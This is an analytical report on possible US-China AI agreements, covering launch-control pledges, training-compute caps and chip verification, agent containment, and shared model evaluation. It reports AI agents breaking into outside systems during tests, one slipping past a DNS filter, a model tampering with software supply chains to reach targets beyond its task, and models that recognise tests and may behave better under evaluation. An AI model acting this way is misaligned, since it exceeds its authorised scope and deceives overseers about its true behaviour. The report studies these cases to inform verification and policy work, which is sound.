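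The United States and Russia have made an unverifiable nuclear promise before. In January 1994 Bill Clinton and Boris Yeltsin agreed to stop aiming their strategic missiles at each other, and Clinton made a similar arrangement with China in 1998. Neither side could see the targets stored in the other's guidance computers, and crews could restore the old ones within minutes. Clinton reassured American audiences that no Russian missiles were pointed at their children, but the missiles remained just as ready to fire.

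A pledge on human control is somewhat better than that, because each government has its own reasons to keep it. If a machine launched by mistake, retaliation would destroy the country that built it. A state that keeps humans in charge usually isn't giving up a tempting advantage, so detecting cheating matters less. The temptation to automate appears when leaders fear that a surprise attack will kill them before they can respond. Soviet planners built Perimeter because of that fear, and a state in the same position would have the strongest reason to automate and to hide it.

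Outsiders can find partial evidence of compliance in the laws, budgets and testimony that the United States publishes, but China and Russia publish far less. All three could at least state which steps in the launch chain the pledge covers and describe in general terms what a human must do at each. These statements would be specific enough that a defector or an intercepted manual might expose a false one.

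### Whether the pledge costs anything

Critics can fairly object that a promise like this changes nothing, because no nuclear power planned to let AI launch its weapons. A source made nearly the same point to the South China Morning Post about the Shenzhen talks, according to RBC-Ukraine, saying that the subject would not require a drastic change of policy and could be a relatively simple step towards cooperation. Political scientists who study compliance would call this a shallow agreement. The promise also lets leaders announce progress on AI and nuclear weapons while leaving out the warning and advice steps, where governments want to use AI.

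Soviet planners considered a fully automatic launch system, and in 2019 two American analysts, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, argued that the United States needed its own "dead hand" with AI because new missiles were shortening the time to respond. Their proposal found little support, but they knew the subject, and their reasoning gets stronger as flight times get shorter.

Defenders of the pledge to keep humans in charge of nuclear launch decisions argue that agreeing on the rule is easy while nobody wants to break it but might be impossible during an arms race. If a general proposes automatic retaliation after a rival deploys a faster missile, officials who object can point to their own president's public commitment, and so can the rival.

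The record of similar statements gives this reply only modest support. Reagan and Gorbachev declared in 1985 that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought, and the five main nuclear powers repeated the statement in January 2022. Within two months Russia had invaded Ukraine and put its nuclear forces on special alert. The statement did not prevent Russia's nuclear threats, but it gave other governments agreed words to condemn them with. No state has used a nuclear weapon, though nobody can tell how much the statement contributed to that.

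The Shenzhen summit also casts doubt on the claim that the pledge would require no sacrifice. The three presidents left the pledge out of their declaration, which included a line on nuclear war, even though their negotiators had discussed it for weeks. They may simply have had too little time to agree on the wording. But one of the three countries may have seen the pledge as a sacrifice, and if that country ever signed it, the pledge would be worth more than its critics think.

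A promise about the warning step would demand more of governments and would probably be more useful. A government would have to limit tools that its rival might be using, or pay for a second source of evidence that it would rather not fund. The one modest precedent also began with a fear about software. In the last weeks of 1999, engineers worried that computers would misread the year 2000, so Russian officers went to an air base in Colorado to watch American warning data alongside American officers. The two countries agreed in June 2000 to build a permanent centre of the same kind in Moscow, but it never opened.

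## Limits on dangerous training and deployment

Unlike the promises about nuclear launch, limits on training and deployment would restrict which AI models companies can build. They are the closest counterpart to the 1963 test ban, which prohibited the nuclear explosions that other countries could detect and left the rest legal.

Scientists had proposed limits well before the summer of 2026. In March 2024 Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Andrew Yao and other researchers from China and the West met in Beijing as the International Dialogues on AI Safety. They agreed on five "red lines", under which no AI system should copy or improve itself without human approval, seek undue power, help anyone build weapons of mass destruction, carry out damaging cyberattacks on its own, or mislead its developers about any of this. In September 2025 the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which more than 200 prominent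 people signed, asked governments to agree on such limits, with ways to enforce them, by the end of 2026. That deadline is weeks away, and no such agreement exists.

Most of these red lines describe what a finished system can do, which outsiders cannot know in advance and developers often can't either. A treaty needs something an inspector can count or a satellite can photograph, so the most detailed proposals limit the computing used to train a model.

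### A cap on training compute

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a complete draft treaty of this kind. It comes from the Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that thinks superintelligence could wipe out humanity. The draft bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and further training of an existing model above 10²³ FLOP. A run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP could start only after American and Chinese inspectors at the site had both approved it in writing.

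The draft would let anyone freely train models using less than 10²² FLOP, which 16 high-end chips can perform in about a week. People could also keep using the models they already have, and a technical body could exempt work it considered safe, such as self-driving cars. The draft would still be severe, since the developer of DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, could not legally train it again.

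Scher and colleagues would rather limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training, so they limit compute instead. Others who accept this reasoning choose very different limits. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, found four proposals that name a cap, with caps from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP. European law uses 10²⁵ FLOP as a threshold for extra duties, not as a cap.

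The signs of a breach depend on the size of the run. Suppose a treaty caps training runs at 10²⁶ FLOP and a government wants to train a model of that size in secret. A chip that can perform 10¹⁵ operations per second, running at 40 per cent of capacity, completes about 3.1 × 10²¹ operations in 90 days, so the government would need about 32,000 chips to finish in that time. At 1.4 kilowatts each, including cooling, the chips would draw 45 megawatts, about as much as 35,000 American homes.

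According to Koopmanschap and Barten, satellites can reliably find data centres above about 10 MW, mainly because of their large cooling equipment. But at around 1 MW, the cooling units look like those on a hospital or a supermarket. A centre with 100 chips fits inside a 12-metre shipping container.

The difficulty is that developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing. Scher and colleagues estimate that the computing needed has historically fallen by a factor of three each year. If this trend continues, the run in the example would need less computing, as follows.

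| Years after the treaty | Compute for the same capability | Chips for a 90-day run | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ FLOP | 32,000 | 45 MW |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 10,700 | 15 MW |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 3,600 | 5 MW |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 1,200 | 1.7 MW |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 400 | 0.6 MW |

If negotiators leave the cap at 10²⁶ FLOP, it stays easy to check but stops limiting much. After two years, a compliant developer could train a model that would have needed 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP when the treaty began. If negotiators instead lower the cap each year to hold capability steady, runs just over the cap would fall below the 10 MW line before the end of the second year. After four years, the cap would be close to the one in the MIRI draft, and satellites could not help enforce it.

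A cheat could cut the original run's needs to about 8,000 chips and 11 MW by spreading it over a year instead of 90 days. Splitting the work between several sites is also becoming easier. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reports that start-ups have already trained models with up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections, although these are far smaller than frontier models.

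These estimates are rough. The 10 MW threshold comes from a single open-source classifier, which found every data centre in its sample above that size and missed the four smaller ones. Intelligence agencies can probably detect more, because they also have informants and sales records. But a government can make a site harder to find by hiding it, and Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could fully rule out a concealed centre of 10,000 to 100,000 chips. They estimate that about a million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips have no traceable owner. If anyone could gather those chips in one place, they would be enough for 30 runs like the one in the example.

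Scher and colleagues would ban research that makes training more efficient. They expect that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do this work, so interviews and whistleblowers could reveal a breach. They admit that this is the most extreme part of their draft, but they included it because a single invention can greatly reduce the compute needed for training. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, saved about two years' worth of compute. But a government that wanted to cheat could hide a few dozen mathematicians far more easily than 32,000 chips.

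Developers can also improve a model in ways that a cap on the main training run doesn't cover. They can continue training a small model after the counted run, have it learn from a larger model's answers, or let it use more computing on each question once it is in use. Ansari lists these among the known loopholes. The MIRI draft partly closes them with a lower cap on further training, but it does not limit the computing that finished models use.

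### Internal deployment and underground tests

Satellite images can show a building with cooling towers but not what the chips inside are doing. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate that between 335 and 1,325 data centres worldwide draw more than 10 MW. Most do ordinary work, so an owner who says that a large centre is used to answer customers' questions will often be telling the truth.

Internal deployment is hard for outsiders to detect. Customers, researchers and rivals can examine a model once a company releases it, but if the company uses it only for its own research, outsiders see just a data centre using electricity as before. The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty left a similar gap by allowing underground nuclear tests, which let the United States and the Soviet Union keep improving their weapons without spreading fallout to other countries. A rule that covered only public release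 would likewise let a company use an unreleased model to design the next one.

Internal AI work is harder to monitor than underground nuclear tests were, and it has caused a larger share of the accidents. Seismographs could detect larger underground explosions from another country, but nobody has an instrument that detects an AI model running in a distant building. The fallout in the 1950s came from open-air tests, whereas OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and the Australian health portal during internal tests. A limit on public release would not have prevented either break-in.

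### AI systems that build their successors

The Beijing scientists' red line against AI improving itself without human approval applies directly to internal deployment. A ban based on it would stop companies from letting AI systems choose the research direction, run the experiments and train the next model with no person in charge. The fear is that each generation of AI would build a better one faster than people could check it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in September 2026 that such self-improvement "is starting to happen across the industry".

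A breach would be hard to detect from outside because the chips draw the same power whether a person or a model planned the experiment. Other governments would have to rely on employees to disclose it, or notice that a company was improving its models faster than its staff's work could explain.

Almost everything companies do now would stay legal, including having AI write most of the code, as long as a person approved the result. But that approval can involve very little review. If agents propose 200 experiments a day and one researcher signs them all off in eight hours, each gets 2.4 minutes. An inspector could check that the signatures exist but would struggle to tell whether the researcher had understood what she signed. The nuclear pledges have the same weakness, and governments have less reason to keep this promise than those, because human approval slows the work.

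An inspector could apply a narrower rule, such as one requiring a named person to approve in writing every training run above a certain size and the company to keep the records. Some researchers have suggested going further and having chips start a large run only after several governments have each supplied a cryptographic key, much as two officers must turn keys to launch a missile. Ansari considers this idea speculative because nobody has built a prototype.

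### Training for weapons design

Treaties from 1972 and 1993 already ban biological and chemical weapons. A training limit would add a ban on training AI models to help design them. This limit has an advantage over the other candidates because neither Washington nor Beijing gains anything if a terrorist gets such help. It would almost certainly exclude nuclear weapons, because states that have them use advanced computing in their own weapons laboratories.

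Breaches would be very difficult to detect, even more so than breaches of a compute cap, because specialised biology models can be small. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which his successor revoked in January 2025, required reports on general models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, but set the threshold at 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences. A 90-day run at the lower threshold takes 32 of the chips in the earlier example and about 45 kilowatts, far less power than a supermarket uses.

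The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention also has a discouraging record. It has no inspection body, and the Soviet Union built a huge secret biological weapons programme after signing it. Western governments learned the programme's scale only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989.

A ban on training models for weapons design would miss the more likely source of danger, which is general models. A model trained on most of the world's scientific literature picks up knowledge of pathogens even if nobody intends it to, and its developer could honestly say that it had trained nothing for weapons design. Drug research, which would remain legal, also uses many of the same methods. The useful part of such a rule would therefore be requiring developers to remove dangerous material from training data and test whether the finished model helps with weapons. Another government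 could check compliance only if it could test the model too.

### Agents under test and the open internet

Of the candidate limits, a ban on open internet access for agents under test would best fit the events of 2026. A company could still test how well an agent breaks into computers, but only on machines sealed off from everyone else's. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July. The Press Trust of India reported that on 20 September another OpenAI agent, in a training run, got past a filter on DNS, the system that turns website names into addresses, and sent questions to an outside chatbot.

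These cases show that a rule would have to cover results, since OpenAI had tried to keep its agents in and a rule about intentions would be too weak. The 1963 treaty offers a model, as it allowed underground tests unless their debris crossed a border. An AI version could let companies test what they like as long as no agent touches a foreign system. Much of the evidence would then come from victims' own records, though the Australian case showed that victims may not look until somebody tells them.

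The limits would leave a great deal legal. Companies could still train agents to attack computer networks, and ordinary commercial agents would keep using the internet because customers buy them for that. Training would be somewhat less realistic, because developers would have to build copies of websites for their agents to practise on.

American companies have already accepted something similar at home. Mediafax's *Casa Albă stabilește termene pentru companiile AI care au semnat acordul*, drawing on a Reuters story, reports that six of them signed a voluntary accord with the White House in September and later agreed to a timetable for it. The accord includes internal controls meant to stop models from unexpectedly gaining access to digital or technical systems. By 31 December the companies are to announce how they will introduce the controls, and by 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum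 standards. They must also hire an outside auditor. The accord would give American negotiators a text to start from, although nothing suggests that Chinese companies have promised the same.

### Publishing model weights

A limit on releasing weights would forbid companies to publish the weights of models above some level of capability. Companies could still use such a model themselves or sell access to it over the internet, where they can refuse dangerous requests and cut off abusive customers. A breach would be obvious, because anyone could download the published weights.

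But detection would come too late. Once thousands of people have copied the weights, no government can get them back, and users can retrain a model so it no longer refuses harmful requests. Even the MIRI draft accepts that people will keep using existing open models, and tries only to stop large modifications. Theft is another gap, because a government that stole a model's weights would have no reason to publish them.

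The rule would also hurt China much more than the United States. Chinese companies have built their international following largely on open models, while the leading American companies mostly sell access to theirs. During the September summit, Roytburg (2026) reported in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that Beijing is courting other countries with open-source AI. According to a Reuters story in The Straits Times, Bessent blames "dangerous" Chinese models for cyberattacks and calls American laboratories' technological lead the best defence against them. A Chinese negotiator would notice that Washington was asking to ban the product with which China competes best.

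### What inspectors could use now

Every limit in this section, except the one on releasing model weights, depends on knowing how chips are being used. Ansari examined 20 technical methods for monitoring chip use or enforcing rules, and rated how close each was to being ready for use. The main methods are listed below.

| Method | What it would show | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Power records and heat images | Where large data centres are | Usable now, but cannot tell AI training from other heavy computing |
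| Inspectors on site | Which chips are there and how staff say they use them | Usable now, but needs many people |
| Cloud companies' billing records | Who rented how many chips | Usable now, but does not cover chips that a developer owns |
| Software that recognises training from chip activity | Whether a centre is training a model | Usable now with honest operators; nobody has properly tested it against cheats |
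| Chip registers and location checks | Whether chips are where the owner says | A few years of engineering |
| Proof of training | Whether a declared run was what the developer claimed | Needs research |
| Meters and off-switches built into chips | How much a chip has computed, with a way to stop it | Needs research |

Location checks rely on the speed of light. A trusted computer sends a chip a coded question that only that chip can answer. If the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip cannot be more than 1,500 kilometres away, because light could not travel farther and back in that time. Several such computers in different places can narrow down the chip's position.

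Proof of training lets inspectors check whether a developer has declared a training run honestly. During training, the developer regularly saves a copy of the model's weights and hands over a digital fingerprint of each copy, which reveals nothing about the contents but would expose any later change. Inspectors then choose some stretches of the run at random, repeat the calculations on a computer that both sides trust, and check that the fingerprints match. If the developer has falsified 5 per cent of the stretches, checking 60 at random gives inspectors about a 95 per cent chance of catching at least one. The method cannot detect a run that nobody declared.

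Ansari concludes that the methods a treaty needs most are the least ready. He cites an estimate that chip makers would need 18 months to four years to develop secure meters, and that enough of the new chips would take another four years to come into use, for a total of at least five and a half years. If the number of chips needed for a given training run fell threefold each year, the 32,000-chip run would by then need about 76. Scher and colleagues are more hopeful. They think engineers could refit existing chips in a year or two after development, provided governments had already located them.

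Koopmanschap and Barten reach a more mixed conclusion. Watching chips that inspectors already know about looks feasible, because inspectors could have the power cut off as a last resort. Tracking new chips also looks feasible, because one Dutch company makes all of the most advanced chip-printing machines and three firms make the special memory the chips use. Finding chips that are already hidden gets harder as the training runs that matter get smaller. Their study covers only technical limits, not how Washington and Beijing would each check that the other was enforcing the rules honestly at home.

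Political limits may come sooner. Under the MIRI draft, inspectors could see all the training code and data for any run above 10²² FLOP. A company whose competitors would pay billions for that information will resist, and so will its government. The inspections that Ansari considers ready also reveal the most, while the methods that would protect secrets are still being researched.

### Company pauses and calls to slow down

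The companies have done more to restrict training this year than either government has. Anthropic admitted in July that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests. On 31 August it announced that it had halted cyber tests by outside parties and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a two-week pause in part of the training for OpenAI's latest models. OpenAI also kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August.

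After the escape of 20 September, OpenAI went further and said it would pause other training, testing and use of its most capable models where they had access to tools. By the end of the month it had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a model that Reuters reported had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. The Associated Press linked the pause to agents that had probed American government websites during the summer.

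These pauses show that a company can stop training quickly when it wants to. But each company made its own decision to pause, and outsiders had to rely on its account of what had stopped. The pauses were meant to give engineers time to improve containment, and OpenAI said it would resume when it was confident in additional safeguards. In February, Anthropic had dropped its commitment to stop development if safeguards were inadequate. Under its new policy, it would pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor.

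Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) tries to address that reasoning. It proposes placing outside evaluators inside the companies, then coordinating the pace of development across the industry, then seeking cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the evaluators unilaterally. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to match that, and Elon Musk posted "Dario is right". An open letter called "Pacing the Frontier" also asks for a slower pace. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that the industry did not need to slow down together, although Meta had delayed one of its models over safety and security.

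Coordination between companies is the weakest step in this plan. Competitors who agree among themselves to slow down may breach American antitrust law unless the government gives them permission. They also face foreign rivals who have made no such commitment. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. On that estimate, if every American company had copied OpenAI's two-week pause, they would have lost about a thirteenth of their lead.

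The American government has refused to consider slowing down. After the Shenzhen summit, VOA quoted Trump as opposing "anything to control or stifle" AI. The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026) reported that Xi asked for safeguards at the White House on 24 September while Trump resisted curbs. But a country can keep AI under human control and still train models as fast as possible, and the Chinese government has not publicly offered to train fewer or smaller ones.

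Both governments have understandable reasons to resist a cap. A cap at the level of today's best American models would stop the leading companies while Chinese ones caught up, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their treaty would give up the American lead. China would have to open its data centres to American inspectors while the United States kept restricting China's supply of chips. Each side would want the other to concede first, as Washington and Moscow did over the Baruch Plan in 1946.

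### What the "joint guardrails" contain

No text exists for the guardrails that Trump announced on 20 November, so they include no written limit on training. The September statements, as The Straits Times summarised them, do not restrict what a company may build or release either.

The closest the two governments have come to limiting deployment is the understanding about human involvement in major military operations, which Bessent said had "nothing to do with competition". Neither government has mentioned a limit on training, probably because it would greatly affect competition.

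If the guardrails become a written agreement with limits, the most likely limit is a rule on agents being tested. It would let both governments keep all their models and would address the accidents that alarmed people this year, and American companies are already supposed to be writing standards for it. A shared promise not to train models for biological weapons would be almost as easy to sign but much harder to verify. A cap on compute would surprise even those who want one. Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the political will for their treaty did not exist, and proposed starting with openness and confidence-building measures.

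## Shared evaluation of AI models

An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do, such as breaking into a computer network, or of whether it follows its instructions. Unlike a cap on training, shared evaluation does not restrict what anyone can build. It could also give better evidence of how dangerous a finished model is than the computing power used to train it, which is only a rough guide.

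Evaluation can be shared to four depths, and a government reveals more at each.

| Form | What a state learns | What it gives away | Who does it now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchanging test methods | How others measure danger, and which dangers worry them | Its own methods, and perhaps some dangerous know-how | An international network of institutes; Bessent expects Washington and Beijing to start |
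| Running the same tests separately | Whether its testers get the same answers as others | Its testers' weaknesses, and its models' scores if it tests its own | The network, on models that all the testers can use |
| Testing a model together | How a particular model behaves, and how foreign colleagues work | Any test questions and tools that it contributes | The network |
| Giving foreign testers unreleased models | What another country's next model can do | Early knowledge of its companies' most valuable products | Some American companies, with British testers |

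### Exchanging test methods

The main forum for shared evaluation is the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which began in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Most of these institutes are government bodies that test AI models, such as Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI). UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists the members as Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. Britain coordinates the work, according to Digital Watch's *Global network strengthens AI measurement and evaluation*. China is not a member, but several Chinese universities and laboratories formed an association in 2025 that presents itself as the country's counterpart.

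The network finished its first guide to good practice in 2026. It advises testers to decide what they want to find out before they choose a benchmark, a standard set of tasks. It also explains how to keep settings and scoring comparable and how to get a model's best performance. The advice on performance matters for safety because a tester who gives up early may report that a dangerous model is harmless.

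A state that exchanges only evaluation methods learns about measurement but nothing about any particular model. It also reveals little, since institutes already publish much of their work.

Washington and Beijing are planning an exchange of this kind, but neither government has announced that it has begun. On 10 November Bessent said he expected the two countries to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He had described something more one-sided in May, when the two governments were discussing a protocol to keep criminals and terrorists from exploiting powerful models. AsiaOne's *US, China are discussing AI guardrails to safeguard most powerful models* quotes him as wanting to put in "US best practices, US values" and then take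 them to the rest of the world.

### Running the same tests separately

Two institutes that run the same test on the same model can check whether their results depend on the model or on the tester. The network tried this in 2025, in the cybersecurity half of its third joint exercise. Testers from Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office gave two open models the same hacking tasks from two public benchmarks. They began with identical settings and ten attempts at each task, and then each team changed different settings.

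UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* reports that raising the temperature, a setting that makes answers more random, lowered one model's accuracy but hardly changed the other's. Doubling the amount of text that an agent could use on a task produced almost no extra successes. Faults in the test machines turned up in 13 to 40 per cent of the tasks that the models failed. A more capable model might have worked around the faults, but a low score could still partly reflect a broken machine. Two governments could therefore honestly publish different scores for the same model.

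The United States and China could each run an agreed test on their own best model and swap the scores. This would let both keep their models private, but neither could check the other's score. Starting with open models would be easier because both countries can download them. The American testing centre did not need Beijing's permission when it published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek in September 2025.

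### Testing a model together

In a joint test, several countries share the work of producing one set of results. Institutes from the United States, Britain and Singapore led the network's first joint test in November 2024, using Meta's open model Llama 3.1. *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), from the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, describes the second, which examined how well models follow safety rules in different languages.

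Singapore led the other half of the third exercise, which tested whether AI agents would leak sensitive information or help with fraud. The testers used about 1,500 tasks in nine languages, including Mandarin, Farsi and Kiswahili. France and Kenya wrote new tasks, and six countries translated the material and checked the results in their own languages.

Even in its best language, one model acting as an agent behaved safely only about 57 per cent of the time, and the other about 35 per cent. The rate reached 60 to 70 per cent for a few combinations of model and risk, compared with about 99 per cent in the earlier exercise, which tested conversation. The two exercises used different models and topics, and the samples were small, so the gap only suggests that agents are harder to make safe than chatbots.

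The participants also used two other AI models to grade the agents. Human reviewers disagreed with one AI judge about 23 per cent of the time and with the other about 28 per cent, usually because the judge was too lenient. The gap between good and bad agents was sometimes no larger than these disagreement rates. If Washington and Beijing each used their own AI judge, they could end up disputing the judges' reliability.

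The participants gave little beyond their staff's time, except for France and Kenya, which supplied new tasks and tools. The network concealed the models' names, which made the exercise easier to join but prevented anyone from using the results to choose a safer product. The United States is not listed as a participant in the third exercise, although the American centre hosted a network meeting in San Diego in December 2025. The centre's parent agency, NIST (2026), said it would use the network to "advocate for U.S. interests".

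### Access to unreleased models

A government learns most about a model by testing it before release. Britain has built a large testing team since November 2023, according to UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, and some American companies let it test their unreleased models. In late 2024, the British and American institutes jointly tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1.

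The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports that British testers ran a version of OpenAI's Astra without the filters that normally block cyberattacks. In 29.2 per cent of simulated runs, the model, without being asked, tampered with software that others would install, in order to reach targets outside its task. An older OpenAI model did so in 6.3 per cent.

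Britain is an American ally and has no comparable model. A Chinese tester would be a competitor, and could learn which abilities to copy and how soon the model would be released. By asking enough questions, the tester could also collect answers for training a Chinese model. The US government might limit this by allowing a fixed number of questions over a remote connection, but then the tester would be less likely to find a hidden flaw.

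The American government has arranged access to companies' AI models for itself. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department's testing centre signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic renegotiated their 2024 agreements. The centre had by then completed more than 40 assessments, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models* explains that companies supply versions with weaker safeguards and that the agreements allow testing in classified settings.

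In June President Trump signed an order asking companies to hand over their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* found that the criteria were secret, participation was voluntary, and nobody had to publish results or name the participants. The same month, officials told the centre to pause its public reports, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. By November the centre had no permanent head and a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to *Crece la preocupación por la seguridad de la IA en EE. UU*, an Associated Press story in El Comercio.

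Secrecy makes these tests less useful as a signal to others. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington, accepts that some details should stay classified, but argues that hidden results give worried people no real assurance and invite suspicions of cronyism. Chinese officials would have even less reason to be reassured.

### Outside auditors and embedded evaluators

The voluntary White House accord of 29 September is meant to bring outside scrutiny to AI companies. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, each company is supposed to monitor its models during training and use, especially for dangers involving computer attacks, biology and chemistry. An internal team and then an independent auditor check that the monitoring works. A committee of the company's board receives reports from both and must ensure that the company fixes any faults.

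The accord does not appoint a common auditor or set a single test method. The companies will meet to write standards, and each could hire an auditor it expects to be lenient. An auditor may also check whether monitoring works without ever testing the model itself.

Amodei's offer in September, which OpenAI promised to match, would put third-party evaluators inside the companies. They could cover internal tests, which a 30-day review before release misses. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test, when no release was pending. An on-site evaluator with access to the logs could ask before a test how the company had isolated it, or notice unusual network connections while it ran.

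Evaluators chosen by an American company would not by themselves reassure Beijing, but there is a precedent for stationing inspectors in the other country. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, up to 30 American inspectors stayed beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk, and Soviet inspectors beside a plant in Utah, for 13 years. They monitored what left through the gates and did not move freely inside the factories. A company can copy an AI model to another data centre in minutes, with no gate to watch, so a resident AI evaluator would need much more access to learn as much.

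### Seismologists and the nuclear test bans

Joint technical work between rivals helped nuclear diplomacy, though it took decades. The experts who outlined a monitoring system in Geneva in 1958 had data from only one fully contained underground explosion, an American test called Rainier. After later American tests cast doubt on their system, a second group met in late 1959 to consider the new data, but each government already knew which conclusion it wanted, and the group broke up without agreeing.

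Scientists kept working while the diplomats were deadlocked. From 1976, a group of experts at the Geneva disarmament talks planned a worldwide exchange of earthquake data, and dozens of countries ran a trial of it in 1984. The group's work later shaped the monitoring system for the 1996 treaty banning all nuclear tests. In 1986 a private American group, the Natural Resources Defense Council, arranged with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to put seismometers near the Soviet test site in Kazakhstan. The two governments first measured each other's explosions in 1988.

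By then they had a specific dispute to settle. A 1974 treaty, which the United States had not ratified, limited underground tests to 150 kilotons, the force of 150,000 tons of TNT. The Reagan administration said that the Soviet Union was probably breaking the limit, judging by shock waves that reached distant instruments. But rock in Kazakhstan carries these waves better than rock in Nevada. By formulas that seismologists commonly use, a 150-kiloton explosion in Kazakhstan registers about magnitude 6.1, while one in Nevada registers about 5.7. An analyst who applied the Nevada formula to the Kazakh reading would estimate more than 450 kilotons, three times the limit.

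In the Joint Verification Experiment, Soviet scientists measured an American nuclear explosion in Nevada on 17 August 1988, and Americans measured a Soviet one in Kazakhstan on 14 September. They used seismometers and also lowered a cable into a hole near the bomb. The shock wave crushed the cable, and the speed at which it shortened indicated the size of the explosion. In 1990 the two countries agreed on new rules for checking compliance with the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which entered into force that December.

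The United States and China could copy this design fairly cheaply. Each would choose an open model from its own country, and both would test the two models with both countries' methods and compare scores. As in 1988, a disagreement would help them find out whether it came from the models or the testing methods.

The comparison with the 1988 experiment is limited because a kiloton means the same thing in both countries, while there is no unit for how dangerous an AI model is. The experiment also served a treaty that already set a numerical limit. And an AI model, unlike an explosion, might behave differently when it is tested.

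### Models that recognise tests

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. In one experimental OpenAI training run, it rose from 2 per cent to 20.6 per cent. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Joe Needham and colleagues, 2025) measured how well models could tell test conversations from real ones. Given one of each, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, would pick out the test about 83 per cent of the time, and humans about 92 per cent.

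Suppose a model breaks its rules in 10 per cent of the tasks it treats as real and in none that it identifies as tests. If it identifies 2 per cent of tests, testers will measure a rate of 9.8 per cent. If it identifies 20.6 per cent, they will measure 7.9 per cent, which is still high enough to cause concern. But if it identifies 90 per cent, they will measure 1 per cent and may approve the model. Testers usually count only the cases in which a model writes that it may be in a test, so the true share of tests it identifies may be higher than they report.

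A model that recognises a network as simulated might also attack it freely because nobody can get hurt, which would make the model look more dangerous than it is. It is therefore unclear whether Astra would attack real software more or less often than it did in the British simulation.

A government could train a model to do badly on tests that it expected a rival to run. Volkswagen did something comparable with diesel cars, whose software recognised an official emissions test and cut emissions until the test ended. Nuclear negotiators also worried that countries could hide their tests. In 1959 the American physicist Albert Latter calculated that a country could muffle a nuclear explosion by setting it off in a huge underground cavity, and a small test in 1966 confirmed that this worked, though less well than he had calculated.

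American researchers exposed Volkswagen by measuring its cars' emissions on ordinary roads, and AI testers can try a similar approach. UK AISI concluded from the third exercise that realistic tasks and tools may make a model less likely to notice that it is in a simulation. Testers could reuse real tasks or examine records of how a model behaved in ordinary use. Researchers with access to a model's internal numbers can also suppress the signals linked to awareness of testing. When Anthropic did this with Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model misbehaved somewhat more often in some tests.

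The best of these replies require more access than a rival is likely to get. A Chinese tester with a remote connection to an American model could make the test questions more realistic, but could not look inside the model or read its users' conversations.

### Tests that give away dangerous methods

A good test of whether a model could help make a biological weapon has to contain expert knowledge about making one. If the test leaks, it could help a criminal, and developers might train on the answers, which could make the test useless. Sharing the results of hacking tests between rivals carries another risk, because a list of successful break-ins reveals the weak points of anyone who uses the same software.

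Testers already publish their findings while withholding details of their methods. The Government Accountability Office, which audits American agencies for Congress, got usable information for planning attacks from Claude, Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT in less than 12 hours each. MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026) says the published report leaves out the prompts and the ways around the safeguards. Canada's institute recommends much the same in ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, which asks evaluators to explain their purpose, method and uncertainty but withhold details that could enable misuse.

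*Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, from the industry's Frontier Model Forum, divides biology test results into those everyone may see, those only trusted experts may see, and those that stay private. Thurnherr (2025) similarly argues in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* that Britain and the United States should share some kinds of information with the network, withhold others, and judge the rest case by case.

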